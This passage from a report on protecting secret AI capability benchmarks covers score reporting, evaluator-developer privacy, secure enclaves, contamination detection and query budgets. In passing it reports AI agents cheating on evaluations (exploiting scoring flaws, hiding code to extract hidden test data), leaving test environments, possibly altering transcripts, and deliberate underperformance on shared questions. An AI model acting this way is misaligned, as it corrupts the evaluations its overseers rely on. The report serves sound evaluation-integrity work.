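| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 32,768 | 2.00 points | 4.62 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 32,768 | 3.48 points | 11.93 points | 61% | 100% |
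| Average | | | 4.14 points | 8.36 points | 49% | 95% |

The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite, which has ten categories. Almost none of the random combinations set a new record for the total score, so the attacker learned almost nothing from them. When scores were reported by category, about 13,000 combinations in an average trial set a new record in at least one category. The final system did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial on any benchmark.

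Requiring a clear improvement reduces the rate of false winners, but less than it does for totals. On HELM Capabilities, when a version had to improve by more than half a point under some weighting, the rate was still 67%, compared with 8% for totals. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but they could also hide real progress.

Limiting people to one category at a time is much safer than letting them combine categories with any weights they choose. With five categories and a 5-point margin, at most 101 versions can set a record, compared with 21 for a single total. This maximum grows in proportion to the number of categories, but it can grow exponentially when people choose the weights.

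Developers are unlikely to get thousands of queries on a secret test, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. LiveBench is still worrying because its 204 reused questions are fewer than the VCT's, and it had one of the largest gaps. A custodian who plans to reuse a test of that size should probably leave category scores out of the reports developers see between versions.

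### The case for publishing more

Guidance on evaluation reports mostly favors disclosing more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under these criteria, a report should include an example question, the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty in the score and the results under alternative conditions. It should also state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator chose those scores before running the test.

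OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators for details of the tasks, tools, computing budget and checks for invalid results, subject to security and confidentiality. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on behalf of an international group of government AI institutes, recommends being as transparent as possible by default. SecureBio, by contrast, gives developers only summary statistics.

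Most of the guidance concerns how the test works, so much of this conflict is only apparent. The number of questions, the answer format and the human comparison score are the same for every model tested, so publishing them adds nothing to a developer's record of results.

Leaving out details about a test's format can seriously mislead readers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on an early version of the VCT, which suggested no progress. That version asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio tested the models in the harder format, which required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A sentence about how the easier format might affect the scores would have warned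 readers without revealing any questions.

None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong. A custodian could provide all of these without releasing marks for individual questions. Reed and colleagues argue that releasing one example preserves most of the benefit of keeping a test private. On the VCT, a single leaked question could change the score by at most 0.3 points, and the custodian could prevent that by no longer scoring the question.

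Results under alternative conditions are a harder case. If an evaluator reports separate scores for one version with and without web search, and with and without safety training, the same questions yield four totals, which add about 33 bits to the record instead of 8.

### Separate reports for developers, regulators and the public

The AAIMES Network suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. It says developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make their models safer. That makes sense for a test of safeguards, since a developer can hardly fix a weakness without knowing what it is. But a capability test usually helps decide how strict the safeguards should be, and a total or a pass/fail result is enough for that. Knowing which virology questions the model got right would mainly help a developer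 who wanted to change the score.

However, a total score alone can hide problems with the test. OpenAI's guidance describes a case from METR, an independent evaluator that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 gave an estimate of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful attempts and excluded those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or scoring. Refusals and broken questions can also distort a score. Someone has to examine individual answers to find these problems, but it does not have to be the developer.

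A regulator or government institute is better placed to do this. It does not train competing models, so showing it the full results does not weaken the test unless the details get back to a developer. Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. The same arrangement could cover marks for individual questions. The regulator would have to be careful when talking to the developer, since asking why a model did so well on poxviruses would reveal a category result.

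The public report cannot safely contain more than the developer's report, because developers will read it too. Publishing after a model's release prevents the details from influencing that model, but they can still influence the developer's next model and competitors' models. While a test is in use, the public report could describe the method fully and give one example question, the score that would count as dangerous, set in advance, and one total score with its margin of error. Once the custodian retires the test, it can publish the score for every question, along with any questions that are not hazardous.

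## Keeping the questions from the developer while the test runs

Limiting what a report contains does not help if the developer has already read the questions. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through the developer's own interface (API) gives the developer a chance to read them.

The evaluator could keep the questions from the developer by running the model on its own computers. This is easy with open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the developer of a proprietary model would have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

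### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define this conflict using sets. Let P_D be the information that the developer wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let P_E and R_D be the same sets with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if both pairs overlap:

P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

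An evaluator may want a version of the model without safety training, or a look at its internal workings, and the developer has commercial and security reasons to refuse. The developer does not need to read the questions to have its model tested, but it does want to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling its access securely. The easiest way to find out is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions.

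In practice, the developer's secrets tend to get more protection than the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues note that outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames, while its own tasks circulate more widely among its staff. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) classify the risks of outside access under headings such as model theft and safety bypass. They are mainly concerned with how an evaluator's access could harm the developer.

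### The case for letting developers look

Some people think developers should see the test because they can help run it better. Anthropic made this argument after METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models. When Anthropic read the final report, it realised it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach.

Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. This is a serious objection to keeping the questions from them, since a badly run test understates what a model can do. The paper's reply is that developers can share their knowledge by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators would sometimes waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

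OpenAI now sends evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent. It found, for example, that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the surrounding software condensed earlier steps to keep the important details available. A developer can pass on advice like that without seeing the questions. But general advice will not reveal a fault that appears only on particular questions, so part of Anthropic's point still stands.

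### Promises not to keep the questions

The simplest protection is a contract in which the developer agrees not to train on the questions. It may also agree not to store them (zero data retention). The evaluator still has to trust the developer to be both honest and competent, because an engineer could leave logging on by mistake.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has given outside testers zero data retention "where needed". But in a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, OpenAI said this was not always possible before a model's release. Evaluators run many of the most important tests during that period.

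Google DeepMind makes a firmer promise. It neither logs nor retains what outside evaluators send or what the model replies, according to a November review by the Future of Life Institute (2025). But this cannot protect questions that evaluators later hand over. According to the same review, evaluators share prompts and responses with the company where both sides agree, and internal experts reviewed model outputs after receiving the raw data and evaluation materials.

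The contract excerpts that OpenAI published mainly protect OpenAI. They treat an evaluator's work under the contract as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. They contain no promise about the evaluator's questions, though the full contracts may have one.

An EU code of practice also has a rule against storing test inputs. Contracts and rules give developers a reason to comply, but they work best when someone can detect a violation. Bucknall and colleagues saw no clear way for an evaluator to check that a developer had deleted the data.

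### Semi-private sets

A custodian who doubts these promises can risk only some of its questions. The organisation ARC Prize does this with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It publishes some tasks and tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it sends through the developers' APIs. It requires zero data retention from every company whose models it tests, but acknowledges that the tasks are still exposed. It also keeps a fully private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "theoretically free from leakage".

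ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the best-known case, a test of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private tasks and 400 public ones. The model scored 76% on the semi-private tasks with limited computing power and 88% with far more. The test did not use the fully private set, because the questions would have passed through OpenAI's API.

ARC Prize later explained that the o3-preview model it had tested differed from the o3 that OpenAI released. Even if the questions stay completely secret, a test cannot show that the tested model is the one customers will use.

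Splitting a test also makes each part less precise. If SecureBio divided the VCT into two sets of 161 questions, the standard error of a 50% score would rise from 2.8 to 3.9 percentage points. The fully private half would be of little use for proprietary models until the custodian found a safer way to run it. A semi-private set limits how much can leak, but the custodian still has to trust the developer with everything it sends.

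### A trusted intermediary

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral third party that can see both the model and the test. It would run the questions, check that each side kept to the agreement, and tell each side only what it needed to know.

This would help only if the intermediary ran the model itself, because sending the questions to the developer's API would reveal them to the developer. The intermediary would need the weights, enough hardware to run them and security that satisfied the developer. Both sides would have to trust its staff, and the developer would have to give up some control over the test. Bucknall and colleagues expect that to be politically difficult.

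### Publishing only hashed answers

Cryptography can reduce the number of people who have to be trusted with the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions but disguising the answers with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that is practically impossible to reverse. Websites store passwords this way so that they can check a password by hashing it again, without keeping the password itself.

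Bricman's procedure has four steps:

1. Experts write questions with short, exact answers. They hash each answer together with its question, so that an attacker has to start from scratch on every question.
2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match.
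4. The auditor publishes the questions and the hashes. Anyone can now hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

The auditor never sees a readable answer, but the method works only for questions whose answers are unambiguous and hard to guess, such as the standard name of an obscure chemical. A small difference in spelling produces a completely different hash, so a correct answer in different words would count as wrong.

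An attacker can also hash guesses until one matches. To slow this down, Bricman suggests a slow hash function, with settings that take about a minute per guess on one processor core. That is not slow enough to protect multiple-response questions like those in the VCT. A question with five options has only 31 possible answers, so one core could try them all in about half an hour. Language models also make open questions easier to attack. If a model gives the right answer once in every hundred attempts, an attacker could expect to find it in under two hours.

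Hashing is also a poor defence against a developer that wants to change its score. The developer gets every question and can check each answer as often as it likes. Bricman considers a future version that reports only the number of correct answers, but notes that an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total fell. On a yes/no test of 322 questions, an attacker could recover the whole answer key this way with at most 323 submissions. The procedure also doesn't stop a developer from doing well and claiming to have done badly.

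Hashmarks are therefore more useful for hiding dangerous answers from the public than for hiding a test from developers. But Bricman warns that the published questions could still draw attention to dangerous topics.

### How an enclave hides both sides' secrets

An enclave is protected hardware that runs code on data its operator cannot read. It also lets outsiders check which code it is running.

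The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory. A cloud company that inspected the memory would see only encrypted data.

The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes to produce a record called an attestation. Before sending any data, a user compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, the user can rebuild the program and confirm that the hash matches.

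With a single user, the enclave protects the user from the cloud company. A secret test has two users who also need protection from each other. If both can read all the software and see that it only runs the test, both can safely send in their data. But the code that runs a proprietary model may be secret, and hidden code could copy the questions out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers could be on the list, because it cannot send data anywhere. Each side can then be confident that the other's hidden code will not leak its material, even without knowing exactly what that code does.

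Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also have to trust that it will not collude with the cloud company and that nobody has found a way around the hardware's protections. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, cites several known attacks, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. The prototype's attestation covers the firmware and the basic software, so users can stop trusting a version once someone finds a flaw in it.

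### A trial run in 2024

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this approach in 2024. Instead of secret material, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a test of only five rows. A researcher first wrote the test code using made-up versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on the supplied model and data. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all the rest writing and approving the code.

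The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial gave useful feedback but missed the main goal, because neither organisation put confidential material at risk.

### The double-blind pilot of 2026

Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation than Google's best at the time. It ran on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange.

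The pilot included two evaluations. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one of them, and its staff judged the responses. The industry group MLCommons supplied the prompts from AILuminate, its benchmark of how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, but the pilot used a further reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

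| Organisation | What it supplied | What it could see | What the design hid from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the code that runs the model | Its own model and code | The prompts and responses |
| AVERI | MLCommons' prompts and its own staff's judgements | The prompts and responses | The weights and some of Google's code |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts | The prompts and responses | The weights |

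Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. The only extra power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request the attestation and check it.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test, which the other side can use to develop its own code.
4. Both sides upload their real material and code.
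5. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and decides whether to approve it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should receive them.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary encryption key.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues lists some weaknesses in that guarantee.

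Google's code was the biggest weak point. The team decided that rewriting it to use only open-source functions would take too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and the approved list did not fully cover it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The operating system was another weak point, because outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy and check its hash. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

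These gaps matter more than they would with an unrelated cloud company, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. AVERI still had to trust the company whose model it was testing. The 2024 trial was better in this one respect, because Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation and neither had supplied the model.

Still, the pilot was an improvement on a promise not to keep logs. With an ordinary API, one wrongly configured log could save the questions. In the pilot, the questions stayed encrypted outside the enclave, so an ordinary server log could not have recorded them in readable form. To read them, Google would probably have needed to hide something in the uninspected code or vouch for the wrong software. Enclaves may therefore protect better against accidental leaks than against a determined developer, at least until outsiders can check the whole system.

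The technical report gives no scores, number of prompts or running time, and describes no failed runs. Its figure for the computing overhead of an enclave, under 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and not from the pilot. As in 2024, the main delays came from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. An evaluator who wanted to test a new version every week would need a much faster approval process.

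Larger models will be harder to test this way. The largest models need many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their system to such clusters. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about a model.

### What an enclave leaves open

Even when the test runs in an enclave, a score that reaches the developer can reveal something about the questions. The developer and the evaluator can therefore agree that only the evaluator will receive the results and decide what to report.

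Secrecy also makes faults harder to diagnose. Suppose a model returns blank answers to 40 questions. The evaluator can see which questions failed but not what happened inside the model, while the developer understands the model but can't see the questions. A mock test would catch a badly formatted file but could miss a fault that only the real questions trigger. The evaluator could write similar questions to share with the developer and try to reproduce the fault with them. If that failed, it would have to choose between showing the developer a few real questions and accepting a score it could not fully explain.

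Agent tasks are much harder to hide from the developer than lists of questions. An agent might use a web browser, run programs and attack several simulated computers over many hours. All these tools and computers would have to run inside protected hardware, or their messages to and from the model could reveal the task. Long runs also need a lot of computing power, but shortening them can reduce performance. OpenAI cites a UK cyber evaluation in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

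Internet access is an even bigger problem, because an enclave protects the questions by controlling what leaves it. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven models over 122 runs and deliberately gave them the open internet access a human attacker would have. An agent that searches for a particular software flaw reveals part of its task to the search engine. Without internet access, the questions would be safer, but the test might understate what the model could do in a real attack.

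Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make cyber tests safer. If a model tampered with its test software, the software would no longer match the attestation and the enclave would halt. But the procedure they describe hashes software only as it loads, so catching changes during a run would require further checks.

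## Leaks that restricted access does not stop, and how to detect them

Even if a custodian hides every question from the developer, a model can reach the right answers without having the ability under test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the defence each one gets past. Keeping a test private stops only direct contamination, in which the questions themselves reach the training data. The other four types (derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired) can distort a test whose questions have never leaked.

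### How a model can come by the answers

A test item can cause direct contamination in any form, including a translation or a paraphrase. Testing itself can leak items. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

Derivative contamination occurs when a test item stays secret but the material behind it is public. A virologist might base a question on a published paper that explains why an experiment failed, and a model that trained on the paper could recall the explanation without diagnosing anything. The VCT's web-search check helps, but a model may have trained on specialist papers that a non-expert would never find. Even the question's writer may not know that such a paper exists. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a very hard mathematics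 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. The preprint let the model skip much of the intended work.

If a test measures what a model could tell an attacker, the model's ability to recall an obscure paper is part of the danger, not contamination. Recall distorts the score only if the test is meant to show that the model can troubleshoot problems nobody has written about.

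Temporal contamination happens when the answer becomes public after someone writes the item. Suppose a cyber test requires a model to find a software flaw that only the test writers know about. A few months later the software's maintainers publish a fix, and any model trained after that may remember the flaw instead of finding it. The evaluator can compare the date of the fix with the model's training cutoff, but developers report those cutoffs themselves, and later rounds of training can make them less precise.

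Distributional contamination comes from training on questions that resemble the test's. A developer could commission thousands of multiple-response virology questions in the style of the VCT. Training on them might teach the model virology, or only which kinds of options tend to be correct. Angulo and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that scored well on mathematical word problems often failed once the researchers renamed the characters, changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

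Acquired contamination happens during the run, for example when an agent finds the answer in a file that the evaluator forgot to delete, or looks it up online. Accounts differ on whether the models that left their test environment in the July 2026 cyber evaluation reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues do not count telling the model not to look for answers as a defence, because the result would then depend on whether the model obeyed. Since this kind of contamination depends on the model, the tools and the network settings, a custodian cannot certify a test as permanently free of it, and the evaluator has to check every run.

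Published reports rarely cover these leaks or how to detect them. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine one evaluation in each of 38 documents. No document addressed all five types of contamination, and none of the 12 system cards fully reported a defence against any of them. The coders often disagreed about whether acquired contamination applied at all, so the figures for that type are rough.

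### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that a custodian puts in test files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and a model that reproduces the string has probably trained on a document the filter missed. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022.

Developers have not used the strings consistently. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong post, the BIG-bench string turned up in GPT-4 and two early Claude models, and later in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google instead filters by the text of benchmark questions, which may well work better for public tests because it also catches copies without the string. But Google needs a copy of the questions to do this, so the custodian of a secret test would have to disclose them to Google.

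A model can reproduce a test's canary string without having trained on the test. The BIG-bench string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, and other benchmarks have built it into their own strings. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public files and on every private item, so a model that reproduces it most likely learned it from the public files.

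A custodian would learn more by putting a different unpublished string in each organisation's copy, because a match would then show which copy had leaked. *AgentFairBench* describes a sensible way to look for matches, which is to search first for the exact string, ignoring capitalisation and extra spaces, and then for near-copies that differ by a few characters.

Failing to find the string is weak evidence that a test has not leaked. Models don't memorise everything they are trained on, and anyone who paraphrases a question will probably drop the string. If the evaluator sends only the question through a developer's interface, the developer's logs will not contain the string.

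### Looking for copies in data and in models

Custodians can also search large collections of text for their questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that can search text on the scale of the internet. The tool cuts each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and counts how many appear in the collection. It rates a question "clean" if fewer than 20% of its pieces appear, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. A person would still need to look at the matches, because a virology question that quotes a standard protocol could be rated suspicious without having leaked.

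The search has two serious gaps. Most developers do not release their training data, and a paraphrased test item may not match any of the pieces. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

Some detection methods need only the model. One uses the fact that the order of questions in a test file is arbitrary. If a model assigns a higher probability to the original order than to shuffled versions, it was probably trained on the file. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that this test is statistically valid but misses paraphrases and items that leaked one at a time. Questions from a developer's logs could easily leak one at a time.

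Another way to detect a leak is to prompt the model to recite parts of the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a public set of 500 programming problems. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to draw memorised details out of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID number.

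This method is awkward to use with a secret test. GPT-5 had the full problem and its solution, and its hints could have revealed parts of them to the model it was questioning. A custodian who used the method through developers' interfaces might leak parts of the test while checking for leaks.

### Rewording the questions

Rewriting the questions can reveal whether a model has memorised items or learned their patterns. Angulo and colleagues recommend that the evaluator choose the types of change before scoring, then report the scores on the original and rewritten versions with their margins of error. If a model does much worse on the rewritten versions, it was probably relying on the wording or pattern of the originals.

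Anthropic checked for memorisation by rewriting questions from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. *Section 6*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on the rewritten ones. Memorisation evidently did not help much, although the new questions may have been slightly easier. Anthropic left another visual test, MMMU-Pro, out of the card because many of its images were in the training data and equally difficult variants were hard to write.

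Virology questions would often have the same problem. Unlike replacing apples with oranges in a word problem, replacing one virus with another may change which cells are infected and therefore which option is correct. Experts would have to check each new version, which would make rewording nearly as expensive as writing new questions.

### Reading the transcripts

Evidence of acquired contamination is usually in the run's transcript, which records the files an agent opened, the pages it visited and the commands it ran. Evaluators already have the transcript, so they don't need the developer's training data. OpenAI recommends reviewing samples every time an assessment runs. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate.

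METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test. METR concluded that its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

Angulo and colleagues separate looking up an answer from tricking the scoring software into accepting a wrong one, because better isolation of the agent prevents the first, while the second requires a better scorer.

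A model that breaks out of its test environment might also alter the transcript. The evaluator therefore needs records made outside the environment, such as a log of all network traffic. The evaluator can also plant a canary in the answer key to detect a model that copies the key.

### Comparing shared and unshared questions

SecureBio regularly compares how models do on shared and unshared questions, which can reveal a score that is too high or too low. A model should do noticeably better on the shared questions if only those have leaked, and worse on them if the developer has trained it to fail them.

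Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 shared questions right (70%) and 60 of 100 unshared ones (60%). The usual test divides the gap between the scores by the gap's standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the score on all the questions together, 200 out of 300, or 66.7%. The standard error is 5.8 points, so z is 10/5.8, or about 1.7. The conventional threshold is 1.96, which a clean test would exceed in either direction 5% of the time. A clean test would produce a gap of 10 points or more, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

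The 95% range for the true gap is about −1.5 to 21.5 points, so a result like this is consistent with no leak or a very large one.

A custodian would need about 350 questions in each part, or 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 70% and 60%. With only 200 shared questions, it would need more than 1,000 unshared ones, because the smaller part causes most of the error. The table shows the gaps that smaller and larger tests could detect if scores were near 50%.

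| Test | Shared questions | Unshared questions | Smallest observed gap that reaches z = 1.96 | True gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Class Biology, split in half | 48 | 48 | 20 points | 29 points |
| VCT, one-fifth unshared | 258 | 64 | 14 points | 20 points |
| VCT, split in half | 161 | 161 | 11 points | 16 points |
| A much larger test | 1,570 | 1,570 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

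If SecureBio shared half of the VCT and withheld the rest, and a fifth of the shared half leaked, a model that would otherwise score 55% could gain 9 points on that half by memorising the leaked answers. Comparing the model's scores on the two halves would miss this about two times in three. About a third of the shared half would have to leak for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the leak.

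The custodian also has to assign questions to the two parts at random. Otherwise, a gap in scores may only mean that one part is harder. Epoch AI's results on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, illustrate this problem. OpenAI, which funded the test, had the solutions to 237 of the problems in the main set but not to the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second, so z is about 1.3 by the formula above. OpenAI had the questions for both groups, so this comparison could reveal only the effect of having the solutions.

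On the hardest problems, OpenAI's models did better on the questions that OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it did not. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 25% on the first group and 55% on the second. Epoch AI reasonably saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. On a dangerous-capability test, though, a developer that had trained its model to fail the shared questions would produce the same pattern.

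More likely, the unshared problems happened to be easier for these models. Some problems were also faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the full test's problems. To check for uneven difficulty, a custodian can test a reference model that cannot have seen the shared questions, such as one trained before they existed. The custodian can then subtract that model's score gap between shared and unshared questions from the suspected model's gap.

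Even a large, well-designed comparison detects only some kinds of contamination. If a model was trained on the papers behind the questions or on thousands of similar questions, its scores will rise on both the shared and unshared questions, so no gap will appear. The comparison also exposes the unshared questions to the developer, unless the test runs in an enclave. A custodian should therefore save it for major releases or for models already suspected of contamination.

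### When to retire a test

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It had found evidence of memorisation in all three models it audited. It had also found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken, so a custodian who retires a test too readily may end up with a worse one.

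For a secret test, a custodian could set rules like these before the first scored run:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A question or its answer appears in public | Retire that question, and the whole set if nobody can tell how much leaked |
| A model reproduces an unpublished canary string or the wording of a secret question | Retire every question in the leaked copy |
| The gap between shared and unshared questions has a z of 3 or more, in either direction, and a reference model does not show it | Retire the shared questions |
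| The gap has a z between 2 and 3 | Report no new scores until a second comparison, with fresh unshared questions |
| The gap has a z below 2 | Keep the test, and publish the gap with its margin of error |
| Scores fall clearly on reworded questions of equal difficulty | Stop using the old wording, and check whether new questions in the same format have the same problem |
| A transcript shows that a model found an answer during the run | Discard the result and fix the environment; retire the question if the answer is online |
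| The answer to a question becomes public through ordinary research or a software fix | Retire the question for models trained after that date |

The threshold of 3 is deliberately strict because a false alarm could lead a custodian to replace the VCT's questions, which would take dozens of specialists. A custodian who compared 20 clean models at the usual threshold of 1.96 would expect one false alarm, whereas a threshold of 3 would produce one only about every 370 comparisons.

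The custodian should also act faster when a score may be falsely low, because that is more dangerous than a falsely high score. If a model does worse on the shared questions, the custodian should immediately stop using the shared score for release decisions while it waits for a second comparison.

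## Setting a query budget

Checks for leaks can miss a large leak on a test with a few hundred questions, so a custodian who waits for clear evidence may retire the test too late. A query budget limits use in advance. To set one, the custodian has to decide what counts as a use, who shares the limit and what happens when an evaluator needs another try.

### What to count

A custodian could count questions shown, scored runs or results reported. Suppose an evaluator runs one version of a model ten times through a 250-question test and sends the developer the average. The evaluator has shown questions 2,500 times, scored ten runs and reported one result.

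To limit adaptive reuse, the custodian should count reported results, because a developer can adjust its model only to what it learns. Ten runs of a frozen model, reported as one score, give the developer only one number. "Frozen" must mean that nobody changes the model's weights, prompts, tools or token limit between runs. If the evaluator tries ten prompts and reports the best score, it has tested ten different versions of the setup.

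The risk of leaks needs to be tracked separately from the number of queries, because repeat runs through the same interface add little exposure. For each question, the custodian can record which organisations' systems have received it, including any search engine an agent used, and how many model versions have been tested on it.

Evaluators of agents need these repeated runs because results vary so much. On its simulated networks, UK AISI averaged 10 to 15 runs per model with up to 10 million tokens, and usually five runs with up to 100 million.

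The long runs also make some of the short ones unnecessary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran each task five times under each condition and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its final score. The average score at any smaller limit t is then

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i, κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used by then, and the last term is 1 if κᵢ is within the limit and 0 otherwise. A 50-million-token run therefore also shows what the model had achieved after 10 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, applies lower spending limits to finished runs in the same way. The estimate could be wrong if a model would have worked differently with a shorter limit in mind, but it requires no further use of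 the questions. The evaluator can keep the full curve and give the developer the score at one limit agreed in advance.

Feedback during a run can reveal more than the final report. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other, only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 without it. On a secret test, a log that ends when the model is told it is right contains the correct answer. A model could also try all 31 possible answers to a five-option VCT question. An evaluator who uses the developer's interface should therefore withhold this feedback, except on tasks where an attacker would get it anyway, such as finding out whether a break-in worked.

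### Limits on how often a developer can submit

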